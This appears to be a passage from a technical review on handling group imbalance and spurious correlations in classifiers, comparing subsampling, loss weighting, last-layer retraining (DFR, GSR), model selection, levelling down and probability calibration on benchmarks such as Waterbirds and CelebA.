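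Another option in their analysis is to train normally on all the data, then correct the predicted probabilities. If 10% of training examples belong to the minority, a predicted minority probability of 10% becomes 50% on the balanced population. The correction takes little extra compute, but for simple models the error guarantee is worse by a factor of about one over the square root of the minority's share, or 3.2 in this example.

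A network that interpolates can often fit random labels too, so $\mathcal R_n$ stays large and the bounds are too loose to settle the choice.

### When the groups follow different rules

The harm from dropping data also depends on how much the relationship between inputs and outputs differs between groups. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied a regression problem in which two groups have the same distribution of inputs but different coefficient vectors, $\beta_0$ for the minority and $\beta_1$ for the majority. Their model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values. They derived its error on the minority under ERM and under subsampling, in the limit of many features and examples.

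When 80% of examples were in the majority, subsampling helped most if the angle between the two vectors was large. When the angle was small and the model very large, subsampling did slightly worse than ERM. When the vectors pointed in opposite directions, subsampling helped at every level of imbalance, and it helped most when the imbalance was severe.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose there is unlimited data and the model can represent both rules but cannot tell the groups apart. It then learns the average of the two vectors, weighted by group size. If the majority's share is $\pi$, the minority's squared error is

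$$\pi^2\,\|\beta_1-\beta_0\|^2$$

Balancing the groups lowers $\pi^2$ from 0.64 to 0.25. For unit vectors 180° apart, the error falls from 2.56 to 1.00. At 10°, it falls only from 0.019 to 0.008. Subsampling at this imbalance keeps only 40% of the examples, and the extra noise from having less data can outweigh such a small gain.

The 180° case also shows that a large improvement can still leave a poor model. The two groups' opposite rules cancel, so the balanced model learns nothing, and the majority's error rises from 0.16 to 1.00, the same error as predicting zero for everyone. When two groups with similar inputs need different predictions, subsampling can't make the model predict well for both unless it also has an input that distinguishes them.

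Maity and colleagues compare subsampling only with ERM, so their results do not show whether weighting would do as well. They also warn that classification behaves differently. In their classification simulations, larger models trained by ERM helped the minority when the angle was below 90° but harmed it when the angle was above 90°.

### Class labels or group labels

What class subsampling does to the groups depends on which class the small groups belong to. LaBonte and colleagues list the group sizes in three class-imbalanced benchmarks, from which one can calculate the expected result of each kind of subsampling:

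| Dataset | Group | All data | After class subsampling | After group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 56 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 | 1,387 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 | 1,387 |
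| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | Non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 18,958 | 12,731 |
| CivilComments | Non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 11,557 | 12,731 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 12,731 | 12,731 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, identity | 17,784 | 17,784 | 12,731 |

On Waterbirds, class subsampling removes more than two thirds of the already scarce landbirds on water. The background still matches the bird in 95% of the remaining images, so it predicts the type of bird as well as before, and the model has fewer counterexamples to learn from. LaBonte and colleagues found that class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on this dataset across three families of image network. It also did worse than ERM there in Idrissi and colleagues' earlier tuned comparison.

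CelebA is different because its one very small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Class subsampling therefore keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Hair color is still correlated with gender, though, since 65% of the women in the remaining photographs are blond, compared with 11% of the men. Removing that correlation requires group labels.

On CivilComments, balancing the classes also happens to nearly balance the groups, leaving at least 19% of the data in each. Group labels therefore add little when deciding which examples to drop.

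### When class balancing collapses

Class-balanced batches and class weights keep all the data, but LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy collapsed under both in long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a pretrained image network, on the photographs and BERT on the comments, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 32. The larger class is 5.7 times the size of the smaller on CelebA and 7.9 times on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy did not collapse on Waterbirds, where the ratio is 3.3.

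LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the model overfits the minority group within the smaller class. Over their 20 epochs on CelebA, class-balanced batches would show each blond man about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. Overfitting fits the pattern across datasets, but they did not test it separately from the other differences between those datasets.

### Partial removal

A compromise is to discard some of the larger class and balance the batches drawn from the rest. LaBonte and colleagues call this *mixture balancing*:

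1. Choose a class ratio between 1:1 and the original one.
2. Randomly discard examples from the larger class, once, until the data have that ratio.
3. Train on what remains, with each class equally likely at every draw.

A ratio of 1:1 is ordinary class subsampling, and the original ratio is ordinary class-balanced training. In between, the model sees more of the larger class than subsampling would allow, but repeats the smaller class less than full balancing would. The best options, averaged over three seeds, were:

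| Dataset | Original class ratio | Best option | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.3:1 | Mixture at 2:1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | 5.7:1 | Class subsampling | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 7.9:1 | Mixture at 3:1 | 77.6% |

On Waterbirds, the mixture kept about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as class subsampling, and beat class-balanced batches by 1.2 points. On CelebA, it greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat class subsampling. This fits the group sizes in the table, because class subsampling on CelebA removes no examples from the smallest group.

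LaBonte and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and drawing the classes at the intermediate ratio, such as 2:1. Mixture balancing, which discards some examples and draws the classes equally, did better. Because the two methods differ in both respects, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from discarding data.

Choosing the ratio did not require group labels. On all three datasets, selecting the method with the highest validation accuracy on its worst class gave the same choice as selecting by accuracy on its worst group.

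The same idea can apply to groups, with a cap on how many examples to keep from each. For CelebA, the cap determines both how much data remains and how often balanced batches repeat the blond men:

| Cap per group | Images kept | Share of the data | Showings of each blond man per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,387 (full subsampling) | 5,548 | 3.4% | 1.0 |
| 2,774 | 9,709 | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| 5,548 | 18,031 | 11.1% | 3.3 |
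| 11,096 | 34,675 | 21.3% | 6.3 |
| None | 162,770 | 100% | 29.3 |

LaBonte and colleagues tested mixtures only for classes, so the best cap for groups is an open question. The memorisation argument gives some reason to try caps that keep more examples than full subsampling does. In its worked example, using the core feature required less memorisation once minority examples made up 16% of the data, or about one for every five majority examples. That threshold depends on how noisy the core feature is, which is rarely known for real images, so the cap has to be tuned.

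Groups of equal size may still differ in difficulty. LaBonte and colleagues found that, even after class balancing, a network's final features varied more for the minority group than for the majority group of the same class, along the direction of greatest variation. The only exception among the classes they examined was in one run on CelebA. The class with the larger difference in variation usually also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups. They did not show that the variation causes the gap, but the pattern is a reason to try unequal caps if one group remains much less accurate than the others after full subsampling.

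## Rebalance only the last layer

A network could still learn to recognise hair from most of the CelebA photographs that group subsampling discards. A compromise is to train the whole network on all the data, then refit only its final linear layer on balanced data. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the last layer combines them into a score with one coefficient per feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues' last-layer test had already shown that refitting this layer on balanced data can greatly raise worst-group accuracy.

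### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the standard version, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). Despite its name, it subsamples:

1. Train the network on the full training set by ERM, without weights or group labels.
2. Run it on held-out examples with group labels, usually the validation set, and save their features. Rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
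3. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression. An L1 penalty, which adds up the coefficients' absolute values, removes features that do not help.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the coefficients.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation set, chose the strength that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

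CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so each balanced subset has 728 photographs. A single subset includes only 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women, but ten draws together use about 1,650 of them. Averaging the coefficients is the same as averaging the ten classifiers' scores. Averaging brings in more majority examples without making any single classifier fit them all, but it cannot reduce the noise from the blond men, because the same 182 are in every subset.

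The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the last column, the first stage was trained without the minority groups, and the last layer was then refitted on balanced training data that included them.

| Dataset | ERM | Refit on training data | Refit on validation data (DFR) | Refit on training data, minority withheld from the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 89.9 |
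| CelebA | 46.9 | 80.7 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 66.5 |

DFR lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points on every dataset except MultiNLI, where the drop was 0.7. On the first three datasets, its worst-group accuracy was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than that of Idrissi and colleagues' tuned group subsampling. The two papers define the CivilComments groups differently. The comparison favours DFR on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56. On CelebA, however, DFR fitted its last layer with 182 blond men, while subsampling had 1,387.

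A small balanced set is enough to retrain the last layer but not to train the whole network. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA.

### Does ordinary training learn the core feature?

DFR can work only if the features already contain the information needed to classify minority-group examples. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the features usually do, and that ERM fails mainly because its last layer gives spurious features too much weight.

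To test this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with grey. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation scored 73.8% on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. Even when every training bird had its matching background, the network reached 94% on grey images, compared with 38.4% on the originals.

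These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have already learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits. When colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting the last layer raised that to 80.4%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation between colour and label.

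The claim has limits. Without pretraining, DFR reached 85.0% on CelebA but only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has too few images to learn good features from scratch. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard useful attributes before its last layer. They refit a classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) notes that many image networks average each feature over the whole picture, which mixes bird and background into the same number. It replaces the average with an attention step that learns how to combine the parts of the picture and is trained along with the new last layer.

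### When can the last layer fit everything?

Loss weights gradually lose their effect in a network that can fit every training example. The last layer has far fewer parameters, so loss weights may keep their effect there. This depends first on the number of features $d$ and the number of held-out examples $n$.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the exact tipping point for logistic regression with Gaussian features. For large datasets, a linear classifier can almost certainly separate the classes if $d/n$ is above a threshold, and almost certainly cannot if it is below. With equally common labels, the threshold is

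$$h=\min_{t}\;\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;tV-Z)^2\big]$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $V$ is an example's label ($\pm1$) times its position along the one direction that predicts the label. If the features carry no information about the label, $h$ is 0.5. It falls to 0.255 if 90% of the labels belong to one class. Informative features lower it too, because the classes are then easier to separate. Evaluating the formula gives about 0.19 when the best possible classifier errs on 10.5% of examples, and about 0.10 when it errs on 5.5%.

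The benchmarks fall on both sides of these values. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer and BERT has 768:

| Dataset | Full validation set | $d/n$ | Balanced subset | $d/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 1.7 | 532 | 3.8 |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 0.10 | 728 | 2.8 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 45,180 | 0.017 | 8,444 | 0.09 |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 0.009 | 3,678 | 0.21 |

On the two text datasets, the full validation set is far too large for the last layer to separate, so loss weights should have a lasting effect. On Waterbirds, the layer can fit every example with or without subsampling. CelebA is borderline because ordinary classifiers misclassify about 5% of its images, but after subsampling, the layer can easily fit every example. Since the groups are then equal in size, fitting every example does not bring back the imbalance, but it makes overfitting more likely,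 which is why DFR needs a penalty.

Real features are not Gaussian, so the thresholds are only a guide. A linear program can test directly whether a particular held-out set is separable.

Weights also do not become useless immediately when the data are separable. Hill and colleagues refitted last layers by gradient descent without a penalty, and after ten times the usual number of steps the layers were still far from the max-margin classifier. One reason is that most features barely vary. These features count fully towards separability, but gradient descent is slow to use them, and an L2 penalty discourages their use.

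That preference can itself do harm. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the L2 penalty in terms of the directions in which the features vary:

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is how much the classifier relies on it once all directions have the same scale. For the same reliance, a direction with 100 times the variance adds a hundredth of the penalty, so the classifier is penalised less for using a prominent background than a subtle bird. *Whitening* the features removes this advantage by eliminating their correlations and giving every direction the same variance. It improved robustness on standard benchmarks without group labels, and it could also improve DFR, whose own rescaling equalises the scale of individual features but leaves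 their correlations in place.

### The best loss weights

When the last layer cannot separate its data, weights work, but the inverse class share is not quite the right weight. Stromberg and colleagues derived the correct one for two Gaussian classes and the squared loss, in the limit of many features and examples. If $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the minority and the majority, and $\delta=d/n$, the two classes have equal error when the minority's weight relative to the majority's is

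$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}=\frac{n_--d/2}{n_+-d/2}$$

The second form, which follows by algebra, subtracts half the number of features, $d/2$, from each of the class sizes $n_+$ and $n_-$ and then takes the usual ratio. The subtraction hardly matters when data is plentiful, but if the minority has no more than $d/2$ examples, no finite weight equalises the errors.

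Suppose 1,000 held-out examples have 200 features, 200 of the examples belong to the minority, and each class centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint. The usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 700/100 = 7. Stromberg and colleagues' equations give these errors:

| Last layer fitted with | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Inverse-frequency weight, 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
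| Corrected weight, 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampling to 200 per class | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Weighting clearly beats subsampling here, because dropping 600 examples leaves only two per feature, and the added noise cancels nearly all the benefit to the minority. Stromberg and colleagues describe the corrected weight as much better than the usual one in this setting, but according to their equations it equalises the classes mainly by doing worse on the majority.

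The correction matters more when data are very scarce. In the experiments, a ResNet-34 was fine-tuned and its last layer was refitted on random held-out samples of different sizes, with each refit repeated ten times. One task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA, which 21% of the images show. With 20 held-out images, the rule gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the higher weight gave much better worst-class accuracy. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best.

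Stromberg and colleagues set $d$ to the number of directions that capture 99% of the features' variance, rather than the size of the layer. For straight hair, that number was three. They call this count a heuristic, and the choice of $d$ can change the weight. For blond hair in CelebA's validation set, the rule gives a weight of 5.5 with $d=4$ and 7.8 with $d=2{,}048$. Their theory and experiments cover only imbalanced classes, so they do not show that weighting beats subsampling when there is a spurious attribute.

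### A separate weight for every example

Group weighting gives every example in a group the same weight. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* describes a method, GSR, that learns a separate weight for each example in a held-out part of the training set, for example 10% of it. GSR first trains the network on the rest by ERM. It then splits the group-labelled validation set into a target set, used to learn the weights, and a set used to choose the final model. The weighted examples need no group labels.

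GSR then alternates between two steps. It fits the last layer to the weighted examples with an L2 penalty, and it adjusts each weight $w_i$ according to how a small increase would change the loss on the target set:

$$\frac{d\hat R_{\mathrm{target}}}{dw_i}=-\nabla\hat R_{\mathrm{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the direction in which example $i$ pulls the last layer. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training objective, and its inverse converts that pull into how far the refitted layer would move. Multiplying this by the target gradient gives the resulting change in target loss, called the example's *influence*. GSR raises the example's weight if its influence is negative. Target groups with higher losses count for more, as in group DRO.

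The calculation would take far too much computation for a whole network, but $H$ is small for a single layer. The penalty also guarantees one solution that depends on the weights, which avoids the problem Zhai and colleagues found in wide networks.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |
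| GSR without $H^{-1}$ | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Nearly all of GSR's lead in worst-group accuracy comes from MultiNLI, where full group balancing had already seemed too drastic. The total learned weight differed between groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) likewise finds that the held-out set does not need to be exactly balanced.

GSR is a weighting method, but it can also effectively drop examples. When up to 40% of the held-out labels were flipped at random, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly, because GSR gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Random subsampling would have kept them, since it never discards anything from the smallest group.

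### How much of the gain comes from balance?

In 2023, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. To explain this, Hill and colleagues first hypothesized that long training squeezes each class's features into a single point, dominated by the majority group. Held-out examples would still be spread out, so a new last layer could find a fairer max-margin boundary.

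The evidence went against it. The features did not collapse on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. The refitted layers were far from the max-margin classifier, and a group's smallest margin on the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. Refitting generally helped only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and did harm when it was less balanced. A network refitted at a given ratio scored much like one trained at that ratio from the start. The correlation between their scores was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but weaker on CelebA and MultiNLI.

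Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to balance in the data or training batches that had gone unnoticed. The Waterbirds validation set is more balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the starting networks had been trained with class-balanced batches. These lower worst-group accuracy in long runs, which left more room for improvement.

The balancing method still matters when only the last layer is rebalanced. On CelebA, group subsampling consistently beat both balanced mini-batches and loss weights, regardless of how the first stage had been balanced. Stromberg and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite for classes. The held-out set contained only about 91 blond men, and the refits used no regularization penalty, so overfitting or noisy training could explain the result, but Hill and colleagues did not test either. The choice of method mattered less for class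 balancing. When class weights had damaged a CelebA network, refitting its last layer brought it back to the level of the best class-balanced network.

These findings are compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' account, in which a balanced refit can recover the core information if the features already contain it. But balance does not explain all of their results. On CivilComments, refitting on balanced training data gave 58.0%, while refitting on balanced validation data gave 70.1%. On CelebA, withholding the minority from the first stage raised the result of a refit on training data from 80.7% to 89.0%. This is probably because a network that has already fitted its minority examples, perhaps by memorising them, produces features that make those examples easy to classify, so the new layer can fit them while still relying on the spurious attribute. Anyone with few minority examples may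 therefore do better to keep some of them out of the first stage than to use them all in both stages.

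## Choose the final model and check each group

Every epoch of a training run produces a candidate model, and trying different settings produces more. The rule for choosing among them can matter as much as the choice between dropping and weighting examples.

### Which labels the validation set needs

Idrissi and colleagues measured how far worst-group accuracy falls under two restrictions. In one test, they chose the model with the highest average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The other test was about regularisation, not labels: they chose only among models with the weakest L2 penalty ($10^{-4}$) and no early stopping. The drops are in percentage points, averaged over the four benchmarks:

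| Method | Drop when selecting by average accuracy | Drop with weak regularisation | Median minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.6 | 9.4 | 39 |
| JTT | 19.7 | 9.9 | 74 |
| Class-balanced batches | 13.1 | 6.5 | 39 |
| Class subsampling | 24.4 | 8.5 | 19 |
| Group-balanced batches | 17.2 | 12.0 | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 10.4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 14.9 | 10.3 | 39 |

Group subsampling and group-balanced batches performed almost equally well when the validation set had group labels, but subsampling scored about 7 points higher without them (68.4% versus 61.2%).

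Class labels can replace much of the information lost when group labels are missing. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets, found that stopping training at the highest accuracy on the worst *class* came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice, averaged over six datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy fell 15.0 points short. Idrissi and colleagues did not try the worst-class rule, so their results show that average accuracy is a bad criterion but do not show that group labels are indispensable.

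On CelebA, the worst-class rule lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.0 points, with wide variation between models. Blond men are 5.7% of the blond people in the training set, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than 6 points on the blond class. Other rules for choosing a model without group labels can do much worse. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), choosing the strength of a penalty without group labels raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6.

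Group labels are also less useful when the smallest validation group is tiny. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men. If 50 models all had a true accuracy of 85% on this group and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 6 points too high by luck. Real models share many mistakes, so the excess is smaller, but the best validation score is still too high, and the final figure should come from separate test data.

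*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports that with small samples, tuning for the worst group's loss can result in a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the total loss. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that with four or more groups, it is better to select the model by the average accuracy of the three worst groups, which is less noisy than the accuracy of the single worst group.

### Why stopping time matters more for weighting

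Under weak regularisation, performance drops by 12.0 points with group-balanced batches and 1.5 points with group subsampling, which confirms that balanced batches depend much more on a penalty or early stopping.

Idrissi and colleagues illustrated the difference with a linear problem that has an almost perfectly reliable core feature, a spurious feature that is faster to learn, and 1,200 noise features. With subsampling, the model learned the core feature. Balanced sampling also worked, but only if training was stopped at the right time, because worst-group accuracy declined as training continued. On the real benchmarks, worst-group accuracy also sometimes peaked early and then declined with balanced batches and group DRO, while it stayed steadier with subsampling. The collapses in Hill and colleagues' long runs with loss weights fit this pattern.

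Each run in a search has to train past its peak validation accuracy to find it, so subsampling's shorter epochs save time in every run. On Waterbirds, 360 epochs process about 1.7 million images with balanced batches and 81,000 with subsampling. With balanced batches or weights, the peak can come within a few epochs, so checking validation accuracy several times per epoch is worthwhile.

### When group labels are missing

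Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose the final model, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) points out about its own comparison. If no group labels exist, one can try to infer them.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, does this with a network that has finished ordinary training. Such a network has usually memorised the birds on unusual backgrounds, and memorised predictions should be more fragile. Kumar blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted label changes. Flagged and unflagged images in each class then serve as groups for balanced batches. The last three columns give test accuracy in percent:

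| Waterbirds group | Share flagged | ERM | Balanced by inferred groups | Balanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

Only 37% of the flagged images belonged to a minority group, yet balancing by these flags recovered most of the gain. It worked because, at these flag rates, balancing raised the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% of the training set to about 13% of the draws. Detection errors would hurt subsampling more, because it would discard most of the minority images that the blur test missed. The evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

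*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also reports that inferred training groups can be imprecise as long as worst-group validation loss guides the tuning. So a team that can label only a few thousand examples should probably start with the validation set.

### Warning signs during training

Plotting each group's training and validation accuracy over the run will reveal most problems. If worst-group validation accuracy peaks and then falls, the model may be starting to memorise minority examples. The collapses LaBonte and colleagues saw in fine-tuning are severe cases of this. Possible remedies are returning to the model saved at the peak, strengthening the penalty or switching to subsampling.

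Perfect training accuracy beside a wide test gap is another sign of memorisation. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, divide a group's error into label noise, bias (systematic error) and variance (error that depends on the particular training sample). When a network fits clean data perfectly, noise and bias nearly vanish, so the gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is approximately

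$$|V_A-V_B|$$

where $V$ is each group's variance term. A fairness constraint on the training data then has nothing left to correct. More varied data from the weaker group can reduce its variance, and held-out data can at least measure the gap.

With subsampling, results may also depend on which majority examples are kept. This effect is part of the variation between Idrissi and colleagues' group-subsampled runs. Models with similar scores can also make different decisions about the same person. *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (2024) and *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (2024) both found that balancing increased disagreement among models of nearly equal accuracy. Training on several random subsamples shows how many people's predictions change, and averaging the models' predicted scores reduces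 the effect of chance.

### Gaps that close because the majority got worse

The gap between groups can shrink because the better-off group gets worse while the other gains nothing, which is called *levelling down*. This did not happen in Kumar's experiment with true group labels, where the gap between the best and worst groups shrank by 31.4 points, of which 28.5 came from gains in the worst group and 2.9 from losses in the best.

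Zietlow and colleagues compared men and women on 13 CelebA labels and tested several fairness methods, including oversampling. The existing methods narrowed the gap in true-positive rates (the share of real positives that a model detects) but lowered accuracy for both sexes. Measuring only the gap would miss this loss, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap. Only their own method, which generates synthetic images, raised accuracy for the worse-off sex.

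These results are compatible with the large gains from balancing on CelebA because the groups are defined differently. Suppose a model correctly classifies 41% of blond men and 99% of other men, and balancing changes both figures to 90%. Blond men, a group defined by label and sex, gain 49 points, but accuracy for men as a whole falls from 97.8% to 90% because only 2% of them are blond.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error on the worst-performing group rather than by the gap in error between groups. They also recommend collecting more data for that group.

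Later work has found both levelling down and trade-offs:

- *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to the practice of maximising accuracy subject to equality, which leaves open how a model reaches equality.
- *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a case in which adjusting decision thresholds for equality cost 13.3 points of accuracy both overall and in the worst group. It also recommends reporting how often the identity of the worst group changes between random seeds.
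- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods, including reweighting, on 44 tasks with tabular data. Disadvantaged groups gained favourable decisions and true positives while advantaged groups lost them, so the usual result was a trade-off instead of levelling down.
- *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found levelling down in a deployed system. Meta's correction reduced differences in who saw advertisements for opportunities, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw them.

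The simplest safeguard is to compare every group with an ERM model that has had equally careful tuning.

### What balancing does to predicted probabilities

Balancing also changes the meaning of a model's scores. Suppose subsampling keeps every positive example and a fraction $r$ of the negatives. Among examples that look alike, it divides the number of negatives by $1/r$ and so multiplies the odds of a positive by the same factor. If $s$ is the model's score, the true probability $p$ satisfies

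$$\frac{p}{1-p}=r\,\frac{s}{1-s}\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{rs}{1-s+rs}$$

With $r=0.02$, a score of 0.5 means a probability of about 2%, and a score of 0.9 means about 15%. When loss weights work, they have the same effect, so a relative weight of 50 on positives multiplies the odds by 50.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the damage to calibration in random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.052 to 0.186 with undersampling, but only to 0.058 with class weights. Liu attributes the harm to altering the data rather than to rebalancing the objective. For the forests, a likelier explanation is that the weights had little effect because Liu grew the trees without a depth limit, which let them fit nearly every training example.

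On the most imbalanced dataset, with a ratio of 70 to 1, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the small training set of about 50 examples, because another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample had the same artificial class ratio, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from that of the ratio. The ratio alone could produce a large gap, since a model that predicted 50% for everyone would have a gap of 0.486.

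The formula is exact only if the scores are correct for the balanced data. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) shows that Platt's scaling, a popular alternative, cannot properly correct a perfect model trained on undersampled data, because it fits a logistic regression to the scores when the true relationship is linear in their log-odds. The paper recommends fitting a flexible curve to the log-odds on data with the natural class ratio. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) finds the formula unsuitable for random forests trained on balanced samples.

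Recalibration does not always correct miscalibration, according to earlier simulations summarized in *Tipping the Balance* (2026). Researchers often fail to check calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies it reviewed.

Correcting the predicted probabilities makes sense for fairness when people act on them directly, such as when a doctor tells patients their risk. An inflated estimate could lead to unnecessary treatment, and groups with the most inflated scores would be harmed most.

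Applying the usual 50% cut-off after the correction can undo what subsampling was meant to achieve. After group subsampling on CelebA, the correct $r$ is 0.021 for men and 0.32 for women, if the photograph reveals the person's sex. The corrected probability then exceeds 50% only when the balanced score exceeds 0.98 for a man or 0.76 for a woman. The model would again miss many blond men, because the correction restores the link between sex and hair colour that subsampling removed.

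To keep the benefit of balancing, one can base the decision on the balanced score and report the corrected probability separately. With $r=0.02$, a cut-off of 0.5 on the balanced score means acting whenever the true probability is above 2%. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) notes that practitioners sometimes introduce this bias on purpose when errors on the minority class are more serious.

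Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tend to produce more false alarms. If a model classifies 90% of every CelebA group correctly, only about one in six of the men it labels blond is blond. *Change is Hard* likewise found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

### Which fairness criteria balancing can meet

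*Demographic parity* requires the same share of positive predictions for every value of the attribute. *Equalised odds* requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates. Group balancing should improve equalised odds, because it is meant to make accuracy similar for men and women within each label. It does not generally produce demographic parity when the true share of positives differs between men and women. For example, the model with 90% accuracy in every group satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it labels 29% of women and 12% of men blond.

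Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give conditions under which balancing works. The part of the input that carries the label must be unrelated to the attribute once the label is known, and it must contain everything in the balanced data that helps predict the label. A model that relies on this part meets both criteria on the balanced data, but only equalised odds still holds in a population where label and attribute are correlated.

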